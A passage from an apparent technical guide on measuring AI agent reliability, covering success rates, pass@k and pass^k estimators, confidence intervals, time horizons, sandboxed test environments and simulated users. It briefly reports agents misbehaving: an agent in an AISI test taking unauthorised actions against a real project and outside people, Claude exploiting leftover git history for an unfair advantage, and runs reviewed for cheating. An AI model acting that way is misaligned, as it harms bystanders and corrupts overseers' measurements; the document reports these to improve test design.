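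Real agents show milder versions of this. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, when agents could make several tool calls at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 (18.2% compared with 13.0%), but GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit (49.5% compared with 48.9%). On MettleBench, Zhuang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 completed more tasks than Qwen3.5-27B (59.8% compared with 56.1%), but Qwen3.5-27B got further through the checklists on average (79.1% compared with 75.1%). Across the 17 models in Li and colleagues' first test, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.74. But the seven agents in Gao and colleagues' laboratory ranked in the same order on both measures, except that two tied on success.

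The success rate is the better measure for someone who plans to give an agent the work and use the result. An expense claim that lacks one receipt doesn't get paid, and a half-finished database migration can be worse than none. The success rate also depends less on the task author's choices, because changing the weights of required checkpoints doesn't change which trials pass them all.

Partial credit is more useful during development, especially on hard tests where most agents finish nothing. A change that moves an agent from the second checkpoint to the eighth is worth keeping even if the success rate stays at zero. Partial credit is also useful in practice when a person will finish the agent's work, provided that the weights reflect how much effort the agent has saved. But passing eight checkpoints saves no time if the person has to start again to find the mistake.

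Once a test has checkpoints, reporting both the success rate and the partial score takes almost no extra work. For deciding whether to deploy an agent, the success rate should come first, with the partial score beside it and the weights published. Pass rates for individual checkpoints are often more useful to a developer than either average, because they show which part of the work to improve.

### What the parts predict about the whole

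If a task has ten required stages and an agent passes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A flat checklist would give this agent 95% partial credit on average, although the agent fails two trials in five. To finish 90% of its trials, it would need to pass each stage about 99% of the time.

Independence between stages is a strong assumption. An agent that passes each of ten stages 95% of the time completes 95% of trials if all the failures fall in the same trials, but only 50% if no trial contains more than one failure. Average checkpoint scores are the same in both cases, so a tester has to count completed trials.

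For stages in a fixed order, conditional pass rates are more informative. Let rᵢ be the share of trials that pass stage i among those that passed every earlier stage. The success rate is then exactly

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

with no need for independence. In Gao and colleagues' laboratory, the three strongest agents passed each of the first four levels in 81% to 100% of the trials that got that far. Their rates fell to between 73% and 82% at getting the result right and between 55% and 79% at restoring the bench. The other four agents lost 60% to 90% of their trials before they had enough readings.

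These figures suggest different fixes. When Gao and colleagues gave the four weaker agents ready-made skills for handling objects, their success rates on the 30 determination experiments rose by 10 to 27 points. Success rates for late stages still call for some caution, because they include only trials that passed the earlier stages. A weak agent may reach the last stage mainly on easy experiments, which would make it look better there than it is.

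### Starting from a checkpoint

Peng and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why an agent succeeds less often on long tasks. A longer task has more stages at which ordinary errors can occur, and its individual stages may be harder. Earlier work can also make later work harder, for example because the agent has damaged some files or is distracted by a long history. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that length itself confuses the agent. To separate the effect of earlier work from ordinary errors, Peng and colleagues propose testing the same agent on each stage by itself and using the results to predict how often it should complete the whole task.

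Testing stages separately is an old idea. According to *DAIL* (2025), the evaluator tests an ALFRED sub-goal by replaying an expert's recorded path to the point where the sub-goal begins, then letting the agent take over. Shridhar and colleagues found that their baseline model did better on isolated sub-goals than on whole tasks, of which it completed less than 5%. Peng and colleagues add a rule for combining the separate results.

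The tester first declares a checkpoint for each stage: the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information it receives and its budget. If qᵢ is the agent's chance of passing stage i from that checkpoint, with all earlier stages already complete, the predicted success rate is

P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The tester then runs the whole task normally, measures the observed success rate and calculates the *horizon residual*:

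Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

In their example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint. The predicted success rate for the whole task is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes only 10% of full trials, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual near zero would mean ordinary errors at each stage account for the low success rate. A negative residual would mean the agent does better in the full task, perhaps because it can go back and correct its mistakes.

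The residual is also the sum of one term per stage, ln(qᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the conditional pass rate in the full trials. A large term shows the stage where the problem appeared, but the cause may lie earlier. An agent that chooses a bad data format in the first repair may not run into trouble until the third.

Existing studies give some reason to expect positive residuals. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Both figures are averages per bug, so having more stages to pass can't by itself explain the drop. Of 663 later failures, 318 involved bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, another software test they cite, agents scored about 80% or more on separate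 milestones, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. No one has multiplied those separate scores into a prediction, so it isn't clear how much of the gap ordinary errors explain.

The comparison is fair only if the checkpoints don't make the work easier in other ways. An agent that starts at "update the API" learns that the API needs updating, which it would otherwise have had to discover. The separate stages may also allow more total time and retries than the full trial. A checkpoint taken from one reference solution may not fit another valid solution, and then the stage results don't describe any route an agent could follow. For tasks with branches or retries, Peng and colleagues recommend replacing the simple product with a simulation of how one stage leads to another.

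Estimating the residual also takes many trials when full successes are rare. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 of the whole task, the paper's approximate variance formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.3 for the residual of 1.41. The agent's success rate could therefore be anywhere from about one-tenth to three-fifths of the prediction. Around nine-tenths of the variance comes from the whole-task trials, so those should be increased first.

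None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed carries out the whole procedure. Two reasonable ways of dividing a task could also give residuals with opposite signs, so Peng and colleagues recommend choosing several divisions in advance and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

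## Repeating trials and reporting the success rate

An agent that makes a repair in 80% of trials fails at the same task, from the same starting point, in the other 20%. A tester therefore has to decide how many trials to run, which summary of the results to report and how much uncertainty to attach to it.

### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from several likely ones. A small early difference can grow as an agent works. If the agent searches a shop for "pet bed" in one trial and "dog bed" in the next, it may get different products, and every later decision builds on those results. The simulated user's wording and the available computing resources can also vary between trials.

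Setting a model's *temperature* to zero makes it choose the most likely token every time, but some variation remains. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this setting wherever a model allowed it and still got different outcomes from run to run. One cause is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks.

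### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated trials of a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task with probability p, independently each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Programmers who tested code-writing models were already using pass@k when Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service.

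The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from n trials, of which c succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ, but this is too high on average. A better one comes from counting groups of trials. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n trials, and C(c, k) of these groups contain only successes. Any group of k different trials has a chance of pᵏ of being all successes, so the share of such groups equals pᵏ on average:

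pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, so

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages over tasks.

Suppose an agent passes six of eight trials and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four trials from eight, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21, whereas raising the observed success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures every group of four includes a success.

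Raising c/n to a power is like drawing trials with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. If the agent's true chance of success were 0.75, the true pass^4 would be 0.32. Over many repetitions of the eight-trial experiment, the simple power would average 0.39 and the group count would average 0.32. A single estimate can still be far off. Seven successes instead of six would have raised the group count from 0.21 to 0.50. The number of trials must be at least k, and more are better because with exactly k trials each task scores either 0 or 1.

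### What the average hides

Suppose agent A always passes one task and passes another half the time, while agent B passes both tasks 75% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^3 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| pass@3 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Agent A scores higher on pass^3 because it always solves one of the tasks, while Agent B scores higher on pass@3 because it has a good chance of solving each task within three attempts.

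Real agents tend to complete some tasks reliably and others unreliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research non-profit METR reports results for a GPT-5 agent on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. On a set like this, as k grows, pass^k falls towards about a third and pass@k rises towards about two-thirds.

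### Choosing a measure

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on. A programmer who can run tests on five proposed fixes needs only one that works. But pass@k is suitable only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. It is a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, because a correct refund on the third attempt doesn't undo two wrong ones.

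A customer usually gets only one attempt, so the plain success rate is the best estimate of how many customers an agent will serve correctly, provided the tasks resemble their requests. Pass^k adds a measure of how many kinds of request the agent handles dependably, which matters to a company that wants to hand over some kinds completely and keep people on the others. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may still be useful to a person who checks its work, but it may be unacceptable without those checks.

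### Results on τ-bench and τ-Knowledge

τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024) reported that an agent based on GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail trials and 35% of airline trials. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must therefore have passed some tasks consistently, while its results on many others varied between trials.

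A more recent extension, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026), is much harder. It puts the agent in a bank's support team with 698 internal documents, which the agent has to search for the bank's rules and even for some of the tools it needs. A task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a bank card, but the card's policies and transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

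GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate across 97 tasks, at 25.52%. No combination of model and search method had a pass^4 above 13.40%, which corresponds to 13 tasks. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents the documents they needed, the highest success rate was only 39.69%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. The same model had scored 98.2% on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, so the low figures mainly reflect harder tasks. Both models have since had several successors.

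### Princeton's reliability measurements

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, measured how consistent agents are across a longer series of models. They tested 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing and file handling, and on the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench without known errors. They ran every task five times. If p̂ is the share of runs that passed a task, their *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of

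(2p̂ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the success rate should be reported alongside this measure. With only five runs, the measure also slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2, but would score 0 with unlimited runs.

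Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models can solve a task in more ways. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

The Princeton team combined consistency with two other qualities into a reliability score. *Robustness* is whether an agent still succeeds when its tools sometimes fail, when data arrives in a different format or when someone rewords the instruction. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much more. Most models handled faulty tools well, and recent models' stated confidence matched their results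 more closely, but many models still did worse when the instruction was reworded.

The combined score depends on the team's choice of weights, and each test used only one agent harness, so the separate measurements are more informative than the total. They still support running each task several times, even when the model is new and its success rate is high.

### How far to trust a success rate

Suppose an agent passes 35 of 50 tasks, with one trial of each. Its success rate p is 70%, and with N tasks the standard error is

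√(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 70%, plus or minus about 13 points. An agent with a true success rate of either 60% or 80% could plausibly get this score. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to five points would take about 320 tasks.

This formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the agent passed all 50 tasks, the margin would be zero, although the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6% (roughly 3/N). The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, is a safer default. For 35 passes out of 50, it runs from 56% to 81%.

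Running each of the 50 tasks ten times gives 500 results, but using N = 500 in the formula, which would cut the margin to four points, is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always passes 35 tasks and always fails the other 15, the extra trials add no information about how it would do on other tasks, and the margin is still about 13 points.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, run into this problem with METR's data, which includes several runs of each task. Their model allows for correlation between runs of the same task and between tasks from the same family. Tasks assembled from shared parts, like the phone faults in τ²-bench, are likely to be correlated too.

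A simple remedy is to average the trials of each task first and treat those averages as the data. If p̂ᵢ is the agent's success rate on task i and p̄ is the average over all N tasks, then

standard error = √( Σ (p̂ᵢ − p̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ).

The same method works for pass^k, with each task's estimate of pass^k in place of p̂ᵢ.

The benefit of extra trials depends on how much the tasks differ. Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and passes the rest half the time, much like the GPT-5 agent above. Its success rate is 50%, with the following margins.

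| Test | Total trials | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one trial each | 50 | ±14 points |
| 50 tasks, six trials each | 300 | ±12 points |
| 300 tasks, one trial each | 300 | ±6 points |

New tasks are a much better use of the budget than repeated trials if the aim is to predict how the agent will do on similar work. Repeated trials are necessary for pass^k. They also help a developer who only wants to know how the agent does on these 50 tasks, for example before and after a change to its prompt. In that case, differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty, and the margin of error with six trials per task falls to about three points.

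These intervals cover only chance variation, not errors from wrong reference outcomes or a lenient judge. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent A passes 35 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 30 of 50. If they attempted different tasks, the difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 19 points. If they attempted the same tasks, the tester can compare their results task by task.

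| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 28 | 7 |
| A fails | 2 | 13 |

The 41 tasks on which both agents got the same result don't favour either of them. The comparison rests on the seven tasks that only A passed and the two that only B passed. If b and c are these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N = √(9 − 25/50) / 50 ≈ 0.058.

The difference is therefore ten points, plus or minus about 11. Pairing has narrowed the margin a great deal, but the interval still includes zero. An exact test supports the same conclusion, because a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time if the agents were equally good. The tester needs more tasks before calling A the better agent.

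To compare two agents, a tester can run several trials per task, calculate the difference between the agents' success rates on each task, and then use the average and standard error of those differences. Publishing the results for each task, as well as the total, lets other people make such comparisons later.

### Timeouts, refusals and crashed runs

Some trials end without an ordinary pass or fail, and how the tester counts them can change the result considerably. For example, in 100 trials an agent might pass 66, fail 20, run out of time in six and refuse the task in four, with the test's own server crashing in the other four. The success rate is 66% if the tester counts all 14 unusual endings as failures, 69% if the tester leaves out only the server crashes, and 77% if the tester leaves out all 14.

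A reasonable rule is to count whatever the agent caused and repeat whatever the test caused.

- **Timeouts** count as failures, because the limit is part of the task. The tester should publish the limit and the number of trials that reached it, since a high number suggests that a longer limit would change the score.
- **Refusals** go through the normal success rule. An agent that refuses a legitimate request has failed, and one that correctly declines a forbidden refund has passed. If the model's provider blocks a legitimate request with a separate safety filter, the customer still doesn't get the service, so that is a failure too. A separate count of such blocks helps the developer find the cause.
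- **Crashes** need a diagnosis. If the agent filled the disk or its harness couldn't read a tool's reply, the trial is a failure. If the test's server went down, the tester should discard the trial and run it again.

METR similarly restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. It sets token and time limits, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. People also review runs in which the agent may have cheated and can change the score.

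The tester should set the rule before seeing any scores, because it is tempting to look for technical excuses only among the failed trials. Repeating every failed trial once and keeping the better result would measure pass@2, and could raise a success rate of 70% to as much as 91%. If crashed trials can't be repeated, the tester can report two success rates, in this example 66% if all four would have failed and 70% if all four would have passed.

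### From success rates to a time horizon

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so 70% on one test may represent much less ability than 50% on another. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in this way, at which it succeeds half the time.

The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to attempt them and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 lacked usable times, and METR relied on expert estimates for those.

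An agent then attempts each task six times, and each attempt scores 0 or 1. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With invented values of α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, and t in minutes, this is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is about 32 minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of about two hours may therefore be dependable only on much shorter tasks. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

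The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR pays are new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled slightly less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

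METR needed the longer tasks because the strongest agents were passing most of the old ones. Cotra estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for five of them. The statistical method also mattered more as agents passed more of the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

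Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

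Trends in the time horizon seem more reliable than any single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR's method treats as exact. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

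A model with a long horizon on tasks that a program can score won't necessarily do as well on work that needs judgement. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

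## Building the simulated environment and the simulated user

Repeated trials measure an agent's reliability only if they all start from the same state and run under the same conditions. If an agent books the last seat on a flight in one trial, it can't book that seat in the next unless the booking is undone. A *simulated environment*, a controlled copy of the databases, tools or software the agent works with, makes it possible to repeat trials this way. It should also keep the agent's mistakes from affecting real customers.

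ThinkingBox is Microsoft's software for running tests of this kind, and ThinkingBox-Bench is a set of 507 business tasks that Microsoft built for it with the data company Toloka. ThinkingBox is the main example here because Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes each part of the design.

### The starting state and the tools

In one ThinkingBox task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and the guest's support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines" to the booking and mark the ticket as solved, with the right resolution code. Because the list starts empty, any request on it at the end must come from this trial.

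That reasoning works only if nothing else can change the records. In ThinkingBox, the agent can change them only through the tools the task provides. The tools should also follow fixed rules, so that the same call on the same records always has the same effect. Otherwise, two agents could take identical actions and get different outcomes.

Building the databases and tools takes much of the effort. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had a language model draft a description of the business, then the code for the tools, a sample database and unit tests. They corrected the code by hand until it passed the tests. The telecom environment they built this way has only four customers and nine phone lines, while the older retail environment has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Yet an agent based on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of telecom trials and 74% of retail trials, so a test doesn't need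 a large database to be difficult.

The records can combine real and invented data. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on services such as flights, restaurants and kayak rental. Its facts about cities and attractions came from Wikipedia and were checked by people, and the rest of the data was generated. The agent sees realistic places, but the test doesn't depend on a live website.

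### A clean start for every trial

ThinkingBox runs each trial in six steps:

1. It loads the task, merges the records that all tasks in the domain share with the ones specific to this task, and selects the tools.
2. It starts new copies of the tool servers and loads the initial records into them.
3. The agent talks to the simulated user and calls tools.
4. It collects the conversation, the tool calls and the final records from each server.
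5. It runs the task's checks.
6. It shuts the servers down, even if the trial failed.

A separate program, the session proxy, manages the servers using three commands hidden from the agent, which load the records, retrieve the final state and clean up. Each trial has its own servers, so a tester can run many trials of the same task at once without one agent changing another's records.

If trials are not isolated from each other, one can affect later ones. Leftover files or a full disk can cause several failures in a row, which look like independent evidence against the agent but have a single cause. Leftover files can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a log of changes to the code) from earlier trials.

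To test the reset, the tester can run the oracle solution and then run a do-nothing agent, which should fail, on the same task. If the do-nothing agent passes, the oracle solution's changes have survived the reset. This test won't reveal leftovers such as an old log file, so the tester should also compare the complete starting state of two trials, including hidden files and caches.

### Freezing outside dependencies

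Resetting the environment restores only what the tester controls. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task a prebuilt software image, but agents also had internet access, and the packages and websites they relied on could change. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. In nine tasks, an outside dependency had changed since the test was built. Eight didn't allow enough time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one asked for a query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected Spark SQL, a different database language.

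Most of the agents that the team ran on both versions scored higher after the repairs. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gained the most, at 12.1%. At least one agent now solves each of the 89 tasks, including some that no agent had solved before. Before the repairs, a developer who saw an agent's score fall could easily have blamed a new prompt for a drop caused by a package update.

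A tester can avoid much of this by storing local copies of the packages and pages that a task needs. The environment also needs a fixed date. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, for example, the correct outcome of a return task would otherwise change after a month. The tester should also fix the versions of any models that play the user or judge the result. Running the oracle solutions regularly will reveal many of the changes that these steps don't prevent.

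Restricting internet access also protects people outside the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with internet access, and an agent took unauthorised actions against a real software project and people who had no part in the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

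### Enough time and memory

The amount of memory and processing time available to an agent that writes and runs code can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results from running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

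The strictest setting gave each task exactly the resources in its specification and shut down any container (an isolated package in which the task's software runs) that exceeded them, even for a moment. In this setting, 5.8% of trials ended in infrastructure errors. The rate was 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit.

Increasing resources to as much as three times the specification made crashes rarer but barely changed the success rate, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on course to succeed anyway. Increasing them further raised the success rate by almost four points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Agents could now use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

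One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing many Python data tools, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code for the solution. Others implement the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use few resources, while a loose one favours agents that make good use of plentiful resources. Either can be reasonable to measure, but scores are comparable only if the limits were the same.

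Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in use but narrow enough that scores at the two levels don't differ beyond chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the specified resources met this condition. Other tests need their own calibration. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which use less memory, providing five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

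The Terminal-Bench team applied this method in Terminal-Bench 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources, chose limits that didn't affect the results, and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the model's output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still occasionally reached the time limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens across the test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

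A generous time limit suits a test of whether an agent can do the work at all. A company whose customers wait for a reply should base the limit on how long they will wait. With any time limit, small differences between published scores may be due to differences in hardware. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the configurations are documented and match.

### Recording and grading the final state

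When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox retrieves the records directly from the tool servers. The agent can't access this view, so it can't influence the grade by misdescribing the booking. For the quiet-room task, a program compares a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one. A language-model judge answers one yes-or-no question, whether the agent told the guest that the room preference is subject to availability, because the records can't show this.

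Microsoft generally doesn't check the order of the agent's tool calls. Salesforce's CRMAgentBench, which tests agents on customer records, sales campaigns and service appointments, is stricter. According to Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an agent passes only if it uses the right tools with the right arguments in the right order, reaches the right final state, calls no forbidden tool and changes nothing else.

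Requiring calls in a set order can make sense in some of these tasks. In one, the agent has to report the return on a marketing campaign without knowing the campaign's identification number. It must find the number first, so the order of the calls shows whether it looked the number up or guessed.

CRMAgentBench also shows how a stable environment helps developers replace tasks that have become too easy. In earlier versions, the leading models all scored close to 100%, which made them hard to tell apart. Salesforce's engineers define tasks separately from the software that runs them, so they could add harder tasks without rebuilding the software. Some of the new tasks withhold information so that the agent has to ask for it, and others include requests that it should refuse. The best model's success rate was 96% on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones.

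### Results on ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft ran 12 models on all 507 tasks, with 20 trials of each. Success rates ranged from 65.4% for GPT-5.4 to 4.7% for Mistral-Large-3.

| | Success rate | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

GPT-5.4 passed 462 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 128 of them every time. Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same success rate, but Opus 4.6 passed about 70 tasks every time and Kimi-K2.6 about 16. Kimi-K2.6 passed about 70 more tasks at least once than Opus 4.6 did. A company could hand over more tasks completely to Opus 4.6, although both models were unreliable on most tasks. Newer models have since outperformed the strongest of these.

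Results also varied widely across the five business domains. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 70.2% of retail trials but only 22.4% of car-insurance trials. In car insurance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.2% and Opus 4.6 only 14.7%, although Opus 4.6 did better in retail. When two related models differ this much in one domain, a tester should read some trajectories before drawing conclusions, because a single requirement shared by many tasks could explain the gap.

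Microsoft sorted the failed trials by their main cause. On average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup in 77.5% of them. In another 12.1%, it made an incorrect change, and in 2.5% it looked up records but never attempted the required change. The remaining 7.9% failed because of what the agent told the user.

These figures suggest that recovering from errors was the main weakness. They don't show how often the same agents would fail with real business software, partly because the simulated tools' error messages may differ from the real ones. If a real booking system explains that a date is in the wrong format but its simulated copy returns only "invalid request", the agent will find the mistake harder to correct in the test than in real use.

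### Writing the simulated user

A guest who wants a quiet room won't usually volunteer a booking reference, so the agent has to ask for it. To test this, the environment needs a *simulated user* to answer. The simulated user is usually a language model with written directions, which have four parts.

**The instruction** describes what the user wants and which alternatives they would accept. It should also keep the model in the user's role, because language models learn to behave as assistants. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that some simulated users began conversations by introducing themselves as customer service agents. Winata and colleagues explicitly forbid the simulated user from acting like an assistant or making requests that the available tools can't fulfil.

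**The persona** describes who the user is and how they behave. Barres and colleagues wrote two for the telecom tasks. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and comfortable with a phone's basic settings. The other is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, gets flustered and shares information only when asked.

Agents generally did better with the administrator. More surprisingly, when the user had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. But each task had only one persona, chosen at random, so these comparisons are between different sets of tasks. Running every task with every persona would separate the effect of the persona from the difficulty of the tasks.

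**Knowledge limits** specify what the simulated user knows and when to reveal it. In the quiet-room task, the opening message mentions only a booking and a quiet room. The booking reference and the wish to avoid elevators and ice machines are in a private note, and the simulated user reveals them only when the agent asks. If the user reveals everything at once, the test no longer measures whether the agent can find out what it needs.

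The simulated user needs a **stopping rule**. It should end the conversation when the request is complete, when the agent has clearly refused it, or when the agent transfers the user to someone else. A maximum number of turns prevents the two models from replying to each other indefinitely. If the user leaves before the agent has finished, the trial may be wrongly scored as a failure. A user who stays too long may make an extra request that changes a database that was already correct.

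Winata and colleagues also direct their simulated users to complete the task efficiently. This keeps trials short and reduces failures caused by a confused user, but it leaves out some of the difficulty of serving real people.

### When the user has tools too

In the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, only the agent can change anything. In technical support, the customer has to make some changes, such as switching off airplane mode, because the support worker can't control the customer's phone. Barres and colleagues therefore gave both sides tools in the telecom tasks. The agent has 13 for looking up and changing customer accounts, and the simulated customer has 30 for checking and changing settings on a simulated phone.

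At each turn, one side either sends a message or calls a tool, and only that side sees the tool's result. But the two sets of records are connected. If the agent turns on roaming in the company's system, the customer's phone can use networks abroad, provided its own settings allow it. Mathematicians call this a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several participants act on a shared situation and each sees only part of it.

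This design also makes the user easier to control. When the agent asks what the phone's status bar shows, the simulated customer can check it instead of inventing an answer. The customer's tools return simple descriptions, and the customer is supposed to use them only when the agent asks, so the agent still has to solve the problem.

To see how well the simulated users behaved, two people reviewed each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. They looked for departures from the instructions, misuse of tools and unnatural replies. An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

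| | Conversations | With any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
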